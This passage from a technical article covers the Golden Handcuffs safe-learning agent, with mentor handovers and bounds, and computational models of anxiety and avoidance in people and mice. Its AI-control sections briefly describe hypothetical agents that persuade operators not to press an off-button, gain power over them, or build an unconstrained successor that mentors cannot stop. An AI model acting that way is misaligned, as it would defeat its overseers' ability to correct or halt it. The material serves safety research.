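This is −1 or less if q is at least 2/(L+1), or about 1 in 524,000 at L = 2²⁰. If the wrapper takes 10 bits and the rule takes 8, q is at least 2⁻¹⁸, so the value is at most −3 and a mentor takes over. If the rule takes 10 bits instead, q may be as low as 2⁻²⁰. The upper bound on the value is then about 0, and the agent may keep control.

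The same calculation applies to an action that would cause E. Its value would be −1 or less, but the agent acts for itself only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it chooses something else. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognizes E, and let C be a constant that covers the wrapper and similar overheads. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. As with the pessimistic agent, the designer doesn't have to describe E or think of it. If a mentor does cause E, or it happens by accident, a mentor is in control at the next step and can shut the agent down.

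The protection weakens as the event recurs, because a rule such as "Halt at the fifth occurrence of E" is slightly longer than one that halts at the first. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence only if n·log₂²(n+1) is greater than L/2^(K(E)+C). If L is 1,024 times the minimum for the event, mentors must have caused it at least 37 times before the agent can cause it.

### How well the agent performs

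Ebtekar and Cohen also compare the agent with its best mentor. At each step, the agent's shortfall is the value the mentor could achieve from there minus the value the agent will achieve. They prove that the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps is at most a constant multiple of T^(2/3)·ln T. It follows that for any small positive ε, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent doing better than its mentors.

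The result assumes that the prior gives the true environment some weight w and that true rewards are never negative. It measures performance only from the agent's current position, so any protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

The performance bound grows with the square of L, so its constants are very large. With L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99, w = 2⁻²⁰ and a single mentor, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until about step 3 × 10⁴¹, so it guarantees nothing before then. The agent may learn far faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

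### The price of a larger L

A third theorem limits how often the expected value reaches −1. It can do so only if the agent gives a probability of at least 1/L to future losses. Each time a predicted loss fails to arrive, the true environment gains weight relative to the prior's average prediction. If the loss had a probability of 1/L, the gain is a factor of about 1 + 1/L. The weight of the truth starts at w and can't exceed 1, which leaves room for about L·ln(1/w) such gains. Losses predicted for later steps take longer to refute, which adds a factor of 1/(1−γ). The expected number of these handovers, over the agent's whole life, is therefore at most

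$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w.$$

The table uses γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻²⁰.

| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Bound on safety handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 10 bits | 1.4 million |
| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 1.5 billion |
| 2³⁰ | 30 bits | 1.5 trillion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 1.8 × 10³³ |

Each extra bit of protection doubles the bound. At one action per second, 1.5 billion handovers would take 46 years. This is a worst case, which the agent would approach only if it kept giving losses a probability just large enough to trigger a handover, since predictions that give loss a higher probability are refuted sooner.

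Simplicity alone forces far fewer handovers. Stopping probabilities add up to less than 1 over a history, so at most about 524,000 moments can be simple enough to guarantee a handover at L = 2²⁰. Many of these come at the beginning, because short rules such as "step 5" and "step 600" can pick out early moments. If the constants were zero, mentors would have to act for about the first 6,500 steps, and each extra bit in the constants roughly halves that number.

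A large L also makes the agent easier to threaten, as a high β does for the pessimistic agent. Suppose a stranger demands 0.1 of reward per step from the agent that earns 0.9, and threatens it with the worst possible reward forever if it refuses. If the worst reward is 0, the agent gives in when it gives the threat a weight above 0.11. At L = 2²⁰, it gives in at a weight above about 1 in 10 million. The agent has never given in before either, so if that looks just as bad as refusing, a mentor decides.

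### Comparison with planning for the worst

The Golden Handcuffs agent resembles the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, but the two differ in almost every component.

| | Worst of the likely models | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a plan | lowest value over models that cover β of the weight | average over all models |
| Worst imagined reward | 0 | −L |
| Setting that increases caution | β | L |
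| When a mentor acts | a random draw favours the mentor, or every plan has a worst case of 0 | at random with falling frequency, or when the best expected value is −1 or less |
| Performance guarantee | at least matches the mentor in the limit | shortfall shrinks at a known rate |
| Chance of causing a covered event first | at most (1−β)/(c_E·w(μ)) | zero |

The last row shows the main advantage of Golden Handcuffs. The pessimistic agent's guarantee can fail if the true model loses too much weight. In Golden Handcuffs, every model has a twin, so the twins' combined share doesn't depend on which model is true. The safety theorem holds for every possible history, even if the true environment isn't in the prior. For the event with c_E = 2⁻²⁰, the pessimistic agent still had a 1% risk of failure. If the twins for that event hold a 2⁻²⁰ share, the Golden Handcuffs agent needs an L of about 2 million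 and has no risk of failure.

With averaging, it also doesn't matter how the designer divides the possibilities into models, whereas that division could determine whether the pessimistic agent considered a disaster at all.

The two approaches also differ on slow disasters. The pessimistic agent might light a fuse that burns for 500 steps before an explosion, and raising β doesn't change that. With Golden Handcuffs, the designer can compensate for the delay by raising L. At γ = 0.99, a loss 500 steps away is discounted to about 1/152 of its size, so an L about 152 times larger deters the agent from lighting the fuse as strongly as the original L deters it from causing the explosion directly.

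Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error. Ebtekar and Cohen get such a bound by comparing the agent with its mentors instead of with the best possible policy.

Both papers also show that a cautious enough agent takes only actions a mentor might take, because "an action no mentor would take" is itself an event. For Golden Handcuffs, a short program must be able to recognize that event, which is plausible if the mentors are simple programs. But a program that predicts what a human mentor would never do might need millions of bits, and L would have to double for each bit.

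### Replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its prior covers every program. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate such a prior well enough for researchers to adapt existing methods. They have not tested this, and they write that only experiments can show whether the agent can be both useful and safe.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one would affect the decision to hand over. Let b be the largest difference between the two predictors' probabilities for any event, under any policy the agent considers. The expected values can differ by up to (L + 1)·b, not counting planning errors. At L = 2²⁰, keeping that maximum below 0.1 requires b to be below about 1 in 10 million.

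A designer can allow for the error by raising the threshold from −1 to −1 + (L + 1)·b. The agent then makes every handover the ideal agent would have made. But no expected value exceeds 1, so once b reaches about 1 in 524,000, the agent hands over at every step. Suwandi also bounds b in terms of the predictor's excess loss in training. Even if the training data covered everything the agent might do, the bound would guarantee a b that small only if the excess loss were below about 10⁻¹¹ bits per episode.

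New situations make this harder because they are rare in the training data. Suwandi gives an example in which the learned predictor is perfect except after one unusual observation, when it assigns a probability of one half to an event that is certain. If the observation occurs once in a million episodes, the average error is a millionth of a bit, but the predicted value after it is wrong by 0.5. The decision to hand over matters most after such an observation.

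Correct handovers don't guarantee safe actions between them. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. The ideal agent values both actions equally and picks A by a fixed tie-breaking rule. The learned predictor overrates B very slightly, so the learning agent picks B. Both agents expect a reward of about 0.5, and neither hands over. But in the world where A gives the reward, the ideal agent always gets 1 and the learning agent always gets 0, however small the predictor's error. Suwandi notes that this doesn't contradict the theorems on Golden Handcuffs, which assume an ideal predictor. But a version for approximate predictors would need a separate guarantee for what the agent does between handovers.

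### What the handcuffs block and what they miss

Like the pessimistic agent, the Golden Handcuffs agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If an achievement takes more skill than any mentor has, no mentor has ever caused it, and a large enough L will keep the agent from reaching it. Ebtekar and Cohen propose using stronger or more adventurous mentors, if formal methods can prove them safe. They also point out that each mentor takes over in a situation that the agent or other mentors created, so a mentor's safety is again hard to guarantee.

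Ebtekar and Cohen compare the design with earlier ideas for an off-button. An agent that plans as if the button did nothing has no reason to disable it. But it may learn that its operators will scrap any agent that ignores the button, and decide to act as if it were switched off when someone presses it. Since it loses reward by doing this, it then has a reason to persuade people not to press the button, or to gain power over them. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own calculations trigger the handover, even after failures that nobody foresaw.

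They list one problem that a handover can't solve. The agent might build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be powerless to stop the successor. Building a successor is also an event, so a large enough L would prevent it. But if the mentors regularly write and run programs, launching another one is not a new event. A rule that distinguishes a dangerous successor from a harmless program may need far more bits than any practical L allows.

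## Anxiety, avoidance and inflated expectations of threat

The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids unfamiliar actions because it expects losses that it has never seen. People with anxiety disorders often have similar expectations about dogs, lifts or parties, and they avoid the encounters that could correct them. Engineers choose a learning agent's prior and decision rule and see what behaviour follows, while psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to try to infer the prior or rule behind anxious behaviour.

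### Avoidance that protects a belief

Suppose someone is sure that most dogs will bite her. A *Beta distribution* is a common way to represent such a belief. It has two numbers, which one can read as imaginary past encounters. Someone with a Beta(9,1) belief acts as if she had met nine dogs that bit and one that didn't, so she puts the chance of a bite at 0.9. Each real encounter without a bite adds 1 to the second number. After n of them, her estimate is

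$$\frac{9}{10+n}.$$

If a harmless encounter with a dog is worth 1 to a woman who fears dogs, and a bite is worth −4, then meeting a dog is worth 1 − 5p on average, where p is the chance of a bite. She should meet dogs only if p is below 0.2. Her estimate would fall to 0.2 after 35 harmless encounters and below it after the 36th. But she starts at 0.9, where the first encounter has an expected value of −3.5, so she avoids dogs, collects no evidence, and still believes 0.9 years later. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior likewise avoids the actions that could correct its beliefs.

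Thinking further ahead wouldn't help her. Under Beta(9,1), the chance that dogs bite less than a fifth of the time is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Even if she considers 10,000 future encounters, the chance that dogs are safe enough is worth at most 0.005 to her, so her avoidance is rational given her belief.

The firmness of the belief matters as much as its average. A man with a Beta(0.9, 0.1) belief also puts the chance of a bite at 0.9, but his belief rests on the equivalent of one encounter, so four harmless ones bring it down to 0.18. He sees about a 3% chance that dogs are safe enough to be worth meeting. If he expects 10,000 more encounters, trying a few is worthwhile.

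Fear can also begin with bad luck. Suppose dogs bite in one encounter out of ten, which makes meeting them worth 0.5 on average. A newcomer starts with a Beta(1,5) belief about the chance of a bite and meets dogs as long as his estimate is at most 0.2. A bite in any of the first three encounters pushes the estimate above 0.2, and he stops for good, as 27% of such newcomers do. Those who are lucky at first may underestimate the danger, but they keep meeting dogs, so they can correct their estimates after later bites. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In 2018, Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied similar *learning traps*, in which people keep a false belief about what to approach because they only see results for the things they do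 approach.

Precautions can preserve a fear of dogs even in someone who keeps meeting them. Suppose a woman considers two hypotheses, that dogs bite in nine encounters out of ten and that they never bite, and gives the first odds of 9 to 1. Two harmless encounters bring her probability for the first below 0.2. But if she always carries a whistle that she believes reduces the chance of a bite to 1 in 20, an encounter will probably go well under both hypotheses, and she needs 70 harmless encounters to reach the same point. Peter Lovibond and co-authors reported an effect of this kind in 2009. They taught people to expect an electric shock and gave some of them a response that prevented it. Those who could still use the response after the shocks had stopped kept more of their fear.

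### Distrust of one's own later choices

A person can have an inflated fear of a situation even when she knows exactly how dangerous it is, because she doubts that she would handle it well. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review, describes how Samuel Zorowitz and colleagues turned this idea into a model of anxiety. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent will choose well later, so it has no reason to stay away now from a danger it can avoid when the time comes. Similarly, someone who can cross roads safely doesn't need to stay indoors.

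Zorowitz and colleagues replace this assumption with Gaskett's compromise from worst-case learning, and call the weight on the worst next action β:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ an action available there.

Suppose a party is worth 1 to someone, but it involves several situations, in each of which she could make a blunder that would end the evening with a loss of 10. If she trusts herself to avoid blunders, the invitation is worth 1, however many situations there are. With β = 0.1 and no discounting, it is worth −10 + 11 × 0.9ⁿ for n situations, which is −0.1 for one, −2.0 for three and −6.2 for ten. The possible blunder lowers the value of every step that leads to it, so she may dread even getting dressed for the party. With one parameter, the model accounts for exaggerated threat, fear that spreads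 to situations far from the danger, and persistent avoidance.

The model implies that distrust of one's later choices can't matter when a danger strikes immediately and leaves no later choice. An experiment by Fung and colleagues supports this. Participants had to decide when to flee an approaching virtual predator while collecting points. People with higher anxiety scores fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once.

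The model also implies that anxious people should care less about keeping their options open. Most people prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even if the second choice doesn't improve their chances. Suppose someone estimates from experience that two later options are worth 0.2 and −0.2. If she trusts herself to pick the better one, having the choice is worth 0.2, compared with 0 if someone else picks at random. At β = 0.5, having the choice adds no value, and at β = 1 she would rather not have it.

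### Aversion to the worst tail

A person can also estimate every probability correctly, trust her own choices, and still avoid a good option because she cares mainly about the worst that might happen. Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan model this with conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, it equals the ordinary expected value.

Suppose an encounter gives 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.45. At α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of outcomes counts, and half of that tenth is harm, so the encounter is worth −4.5. A person who values it this way acts as if the chance of harm were 0.5, although she would correctly say 0.05 if asked.

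Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, looked for this kind of aversion in existing data from a popular experiment. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one of two screens with a 70% chance and to the other with a 30% chance. On that screen, participants chose between two options, each with a chance of reward that drifted over time. Gagne and Dayan analyzed data from the 792 people, out of more than 2,000, who had responded on every trial.

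In Gagne and Dayan's model, a person's uncertainty about an option grows while she isn't choosing it. A low α makes uncertain options look worse, much like the penalty on rarely tried actions in offline learning. They simulated a choice between a familiar option that had stopped giving rewards and an alternative with an average estimate of 0.5. An agent with α = 1 switched to the alternative on trial 10, while agents with α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13.

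The model with risk aversion fitted 40.2% of the participants better than the model without it, after a correction for its extra parameters. Many of these people had an α below 0.2. Standard models had explained the same choices as slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice. The evidence is modest because the average advantage across all participants was small (a score of 368.8 against 371.5, where lower is better). The stakes were also very low, and Gagne and Dayan note that they have not shown the same people to be risk-averse in other choices.

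There are several ways to apply this aversion over a series of decisions, and they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a plan gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to trouble. Once in trouble, the person can accept 0 or take a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, with α = 0.1, she compares the average of the worst tenth of results under each plan. This is 0.7 if she plans to gamble and 0 if she plans to accept, so she plans to gamble. If she ends up in trouble and applies α = 0.1 again to the remaining outcomes, the gamble is worth −2, so she abandons her plan and accepts 0.

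She can avoid this inconsistency by keeping to the evaluation she made at the start, which Gagne and Dayan call the *precommitted* form. In the example, the probability of trouble is 0.1, so trouble makes up the whole tail she was worried about. Once in trouble, she should weigh all the remaining results equally, so she takes the gamble. People who do this become bolder after bad luck and more careful after good luck. In the abstract of a talk, Dayan calls such choices "justified gambler's fallacies".

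The *nested* form is also consistent, but it applies α = 0.1 at every step to a value that already reflects the worst tenth of the next step. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a chain of unlucky events with a total probability of about 1 in 10,000 ends in a loss of 5. Each event has a probability of one in ten, so it makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at its step, and the person values the plan at −5. She chooses a certain loss of 4 instead, although the plan is worth about 1.8 on average. An expected-value agent would need an extremely distorted prior to make this choice. The same compounding makes robust agents refuse a ten-step route.

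Gagne and Dayan also simulated the three forms in a grid where reaching the goal on the right edge gave a reward of 3, quitting by the exit on the left gave −2, and falling into a lava pit at the bottom gave −15. Approaching the goal was riskier than approaching the exit, because the agent was twice as likely to slip downwards when moving right as when moving left. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square. The agent that applied α afresh to the remaining results set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The nested agent quit immediately. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) links these differences to anxiety disorders, in which people worry about sequences of decisions that might end in disaster.

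### When harmless encounters increase fear

In all the cases so far, a harmless encounter at least doesn't make the fear worse. Some writers have suggested that it can make the fear worse, because a frightened person interprets the encounter in light of what she already believes. They call a belief that survives contrary evidence in this way a *trapped prior*.

Suppose a woman rates the danger of dogs at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then meets a dog that does nothing. The encounter deserves a rating of 0, but her experience of it is 90% expectation and 10% reality, so it feels like 0.81. After each such encounter, her rating moves a tenth of the way towards what she felt. It therefore falls by only 1% each time and takes 150 encounters to reach 0.2. If her expectations did not distort her experience, it would take 15.

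The distortion alone therefore slows learning but does not stop it. Her belief gets stuck only if she makes a further error. She might remember each encounter only as "dangerous" or "safe", and count as dangerous any that felt worse than 0.5. She then remembers an encounter that felt like 0.81 as a 1, and her rating rises to 0.91, so each friendly dog makes her more afraid.

An ideal Bayesian can't have a trapped prior. If harmless encounters are more likely when dogs are safe, each one lowers the odds of danger, however slightly. A trapped prior therefore requires a fault in how a person perceives or stores evidence, whereas someone with a high prior may handle evidence perfectly but lack it.

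A correct lesson is also easily mistaken for a trapped prior. A woman who panics at a friendly dog learns correctly that meeting dogs feels terrible for her, so her fear of the next encounter can grow even if she has no false beliefs about dogs. The idea of trapped priors comes more from essays and personal observation than from experiments, and its supporters haven't established how common such traps are.

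### What would tell the mechanisms apart

All four mechanisms lead to avoidance, so an anxious person's avoidance doesn't reveal which one is causing it. The mechanisms differ in what she would predict if asked, and in what she would do in situations she doesn't normally meet.

| Mechanism | Her estimate of the harm | After many harmless encounters | If the danger leaves no later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
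| High prior on threat | too high | approaches | avoids |
| Distrust of her own later choices | right for one step, too high for a sequence | avoids until she trusts herself more | behaves like anyone else |
| Aversion to the worst tail | right | avoids unless the remaining chance is tiny | avoids |
| Misread evidence | too high | still avoids, perhaps more | avoids |

An experimenter could separate a high prior from tail aversion by telling participants the exact odds. The prior then makes no difference because there is nothing left to estimate, but a person with a low α will still refuse a gamble with a good average payoff. To tell the forms of tail aversion apart, Gagne and Dayan suggest games like their grid, in which participants could buy insurance at the start against one or more unlucky slips. Someone who keeps changing her plan after each slip is applying her aversion afresh, and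 someone who never sets out may be nesting it.

A person's own estimate of a threat is useful evidence of what she expects, but it may not be conclusive, because she may not know which beliefs guide her choices. Someone with a phobia may agree that most dogs are harmless and still cross the street to avoid one.

### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Researchers have fitted models of this kind most closely to mice. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, let 26 mice get used to an open arena and then placed an unfamiliar object near one corner. The object was harmless, and the mice could approach or ignore it. Cameras tracked each mouse's nose and tail.

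In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first, with its tail safely behind it. After that, some began to expose their tails, a sign of confidence, and others never did. The time that a mouse spent near the object on the first day closely predicted the time it spent there on the second (a correlation of 0.87). Akiti and colleagues also compared two groups of nine mice, one of which had met the object before in another setting. The mice in that group quickly began to expose their tails, and they spent more time near the object than the others did.

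Among 15 mice, those with a stronger dopamine response to the object in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, spent less time near it. Akiti and colleagues also destroyed the dopamine neurons that lead to this region in 17 mice. These mice spent more time near the object and exposed their tails more often than 17 others that had a sham operation.

To explain this, Akiti and colleagues suggest that a mouse starts with a guess about how threatening an object is, based on how striking it looks, sounds or smells. With each visit, the mouse expects less threat at the object itself, because nothing happens there. But at first it expects more threat on the way there, because it learns that the path leads to something it considers dangerous.

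Learning can then trap the mouse. Suppose the initial guess is 2, the mouse stays away once it expects a threat of more than 1 on the approach, and each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards its new value on every visit. The threat expected on the approach peaks at about 0.77 after nine or ten visits and then fades, and the mouse ends up at ease with the object. If the initial guess is 3, the expected threat reaches 1.06 after six visits, so the mouse stops coming and learns nothing more. If it had kept visiting, its estimate would have fallen back below 1 after 16 visits in total.

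*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) fits a different model to the same 26 mice, in which the mice plan ahead. A mouse at the object believes that a predator might detect it, and that this becomes more likely the longer it stays. It can approach cautiously, which makes escape more likely, or confidently, which lets it explore faster. Each visit without an attack lowers its estimate of the danger. A drive to explore pulls it towards the object, weakening while the mouse finds nothing there and recovering slowly while it is away.

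The model also includes tail aversion in the nested form, so the researchers could ask whether timid mice had more pessimistic priors or a stronger dislike of bad outcomes. They classified 12 mice as brave, five as intermediate and nine as timid, and the timid mice never made a confident approach.

In the fitted priors, timid and brave mice differed more in how firmly they expected danger than in how much danger they expected on a short visit. At the second step of a visit, the average estimated probability of being detected was 0.28 for timid mice and 0.22 for brave ones. But the brave mice had flexible priors and low estimates for longer visits, so after ten visits they had almost stopped expecting an attack, while the timid mice's expectations had hardly changed. Firmer priors change less with experience. For example, ten safe visits lower the mean of a Beta prior from 0.28 to 0.08 if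 its standard deviation is 0.2, but only to 0.25 if its standard deviation is 0.05.

Shen and Dayan describe the timid mice as censoring themselves. Their drive to explore runs down before their fear does, so they return only occasionally and briefly, and they learn little from each visit. But the drive keeps recovering and every safe visit lowers their estimate of danger, so in this model even the most timid mouse should eventually approach with confidence, though it might take a very long time. In the model of Akiti and colleagues, a mouse that has started to avoid the object stays away. The experiment was too short to determine which model is right.

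The fits also could not separate a pessimistic prior from tail aversion. For every mouse, a more optimistic prior with a lower α explained the behaviour about as well as a more pessimistic prior with a higher α. This is not surprising, since tail aversion works like an inflated chance of harm. Shen and Dayan could reproduce the full range of behaviour with different priors and no tail aversion, but not with tail aversion alone, because the mice also differed in how fast they thought the danger grew during a visit.

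A second result makes it harder to read α as a fixed trait. Shen and Dayan also fitted their model to nine mice that met a familiar object in a new setting, and eight of them behaved like the bravest of the original mice. The fits gave them lower expectations of danger, as one would expect, but also a higher α than the brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. If α described a mouse's temperament, prior contact with an object should not have changed it. The difference may only mean that the fits cannot separate α from expectations of danger.

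### Evidence from people

Anxious people avoid more in the laboratory, but studies don't agree on why. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, 372 people learned online which choices brought rewards and which also risked punishment. Those who felt more anxious during the task avoided the choices associated with punishment, even when they earned fewer rewards overall as a result. In the fitted model, this avoidance was explained by greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward. The result held in a second sample of 627 people, and was reasonably consistent among 57 people who repeated the task a week later. Participants reported how anxious the task made them feel, which is not the same as having an anxiety disorder.

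*Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* (Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) reports that people with pathological anxiety disliked uncertain results more than other people did, but gave losses no more weight relative to gains than others did. This fits risk aversion better than a special sensitivity to punishment. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of participants, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they leave open what distinguishes anxious people.

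*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, a review, reports a meta-analysis of 27 learning studies with more than 3,000 participants. People with anxiety or depression learned faster from punishment and more slowly from reward than healthy people. This is a fifth mechanism, and more evidence may not correct the bias it produces. Suppose a gamble gives 1 or −1 with equal chances. If a learner moves her estimate 30% of the way towards each loss but only 10% of the way towards each gain, it settles around −0.5 instead of 0, however often she plays. The meta-analysis combined studies of anxiety with studies of depression, so it can't show which condition the pattern belongs to.

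Other work suggests a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs about results. Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested 101 people, some with mood or anxiety disorders, on a task that required them to respond or hold back under threat of unpredictable shocks. The patients relied more on an automatic tendency to hold back when punishment was possible. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* cites evidence that anxious people also find it hard to stop planning for possible threats. A person who keeps imagining the same disaster may give it too much weight even if she knows how unlikely it is.

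Several findings fit none of these accounts well. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* tested whether a person's general outlook shows up as a prior. In an experiment with rewards, the expectations inferred from people's choices correlated with their scores on an optimism questionnaire. When the researchers used punishments instead, the correlation disappeared (0.049). They tested 51 people and later excluded four. With the remaining 47, a correlation must be about 0.29 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one. Optimism is also not simply the opposite of anxiety, but one would still have expected optimists and pessimists to differ in their priors about punishment.

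Even when researchers find links between anxiety scores and model parameters, the links can be very weak. *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* compared how much people plan ahead when they are trying to gain protection, gain rewards or avoid punishment. Anxiety explained about 2% of the variation in these differences in planning, and it had no significant relationship with differences in learning rate. A clinician couldn't use a link this weak to diagnose a patient or choose a treatment.

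The weakness may lie in the measurements as well as the theories. When Gagne and Dayan simulated participants with known values of α and then estimated α from the simulated choices, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Even a strong link between α and anxiety would therefore look weaker in the data. Most of these tasks also involve small rewards and losses on a screen, which may not provoke the fears people have outside the laboratory.

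### Exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, a therapist helps a patient repeatedly face what she fears, usually starting with mild versions and working up. The patient stays in the situation instead of escaping, and gives up her usual precautions. This lets her find out whether the harm she expects happens, which she cannot learn by avoiding the situation. Exposure therapy is a well-established treatment for phobias and other anxiety disorders, and clinical trials have repeatedly found that it reduces fear, though the fear often returns after treatment.

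The four mechanisms imply different things about how exposure should work. If the problem is a high prior, the treatment only has to provide enough encounters, which is 36 for the woman with the Beta(9,1) belief. Giving up precautions matters because two unprotected encounters can teach as much as 70 protected ones, as in the whistle example.

If the problem is tail aversion, exposure takes many more encounters. With α = 0.1, the same woman acts as if the chance of a bite were ten times her estimate, so she needs to bring the estimate below 0.02, which takes 441 harmless encounters. Even then she is no less averse to bad results than before, and she would be just as cautious about the next unfamiliar thing.

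A patient who distrusts her own choices needs to find out that she can cope, so she should make the decisions during the exercise herself. But changing her opinion of herself may not be enough, because her fear has already spread to situations far from the danger. If she learns by comparing each situation with the next, a good outcome in the last of ten situations takes ten outings to affect her fear of the first. This may be one reason why fears persist after a patient no longer believes in them.

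An encounter that is too frightening can make a trapped prior worse. In the earlier example, the woman's expectations made up 90% of the experience, so a friendly dog felt like 0.81 and she recorded it as dangerous. In a calmer setting, with the dog at a distance, expectation might make up only half of the experience. The same dog would then feel like 0.45, so she would record the encounter as safe and her rating would fall from 0.9 to 0.81. On this account, a person has to work up from mild encounters for the evidence to count at all.

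Shen and Dayan expect forced exposure to speed up learning in their mice too, because a mouse that has to stay near the object can't cut off its own evidence by retreating. But exposure should help to some extent under a high prior on threat, tail aversion or distrust of oneself, so we can't tell from its success which of them causes anxiety. It would be more informative to know how many encounters a patient needs and whether her confidence carries over to other fears.

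### When fear is the right response

A fear can be usually mistaken without being inflated, because it may still be in proportion to the danger. Suppose being caught by a predator would harm an animal 100 times as much as fleeing. The animal should flee whenever it would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of being caught, so at that threshold 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept many false alarms from a smoke detector so that it doesn't miss a fire.

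Akiti and colleagues make a related argument about their mice. An animal can't safely learn about every danger by experience, because death or serious injury would end its learning. A starting guess based on how striking an object is will often be wrong, but the animal can make one quickly about any object, and it may save the animal's life.

Evidence also suggests that such expectations follow the actual danger. Shen and Dayan review studies in which fish from waters with many predators kept further away when inspecting a predator, and squirrels that lived alongside a predator kept further away from it than squirrels that did not. They also note that risk-averse people and animals may do better where there are dangers that nobody anticipates. Their own model implies a risk for the brave mice, because a clever predator would wait until its prey had learned that lingering was safe.

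The argument is strongest for dangers that one meets only once. Suppose an animal gives a weight of 2% to the hypothesis that a certain kind of object always hides a predator, and 98% to the hypothesis that it never does. Suppose also that it loses 1 unit each time it flees and 100 units if it is caught, counting everything it would lose by being caught. If it will meet only one such object, it should flee, because it would lose 2 units on average by approaching. If it expects to meet three, it loses 3 units by fleeing every time, but only about 2.04 on average by approaching the first and then acting on what it learns. A person who is afraid of dogs will meet thousands of them, so a fear that would be sensible on a single occasion can add up to a very large loss over a lifetime.

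Watching other people can reduce the risk of learning about a threat. Shen and Dayan suggest that a group may benefit from having both cautious and bold members, because the cautious ones can learn from what happens to the bold ones. A woman who avoids dogs, for example, can learn about them safely by watching her neighbour stroke one, but this lowers her fear only if she thinks the dog would treat her the same way.
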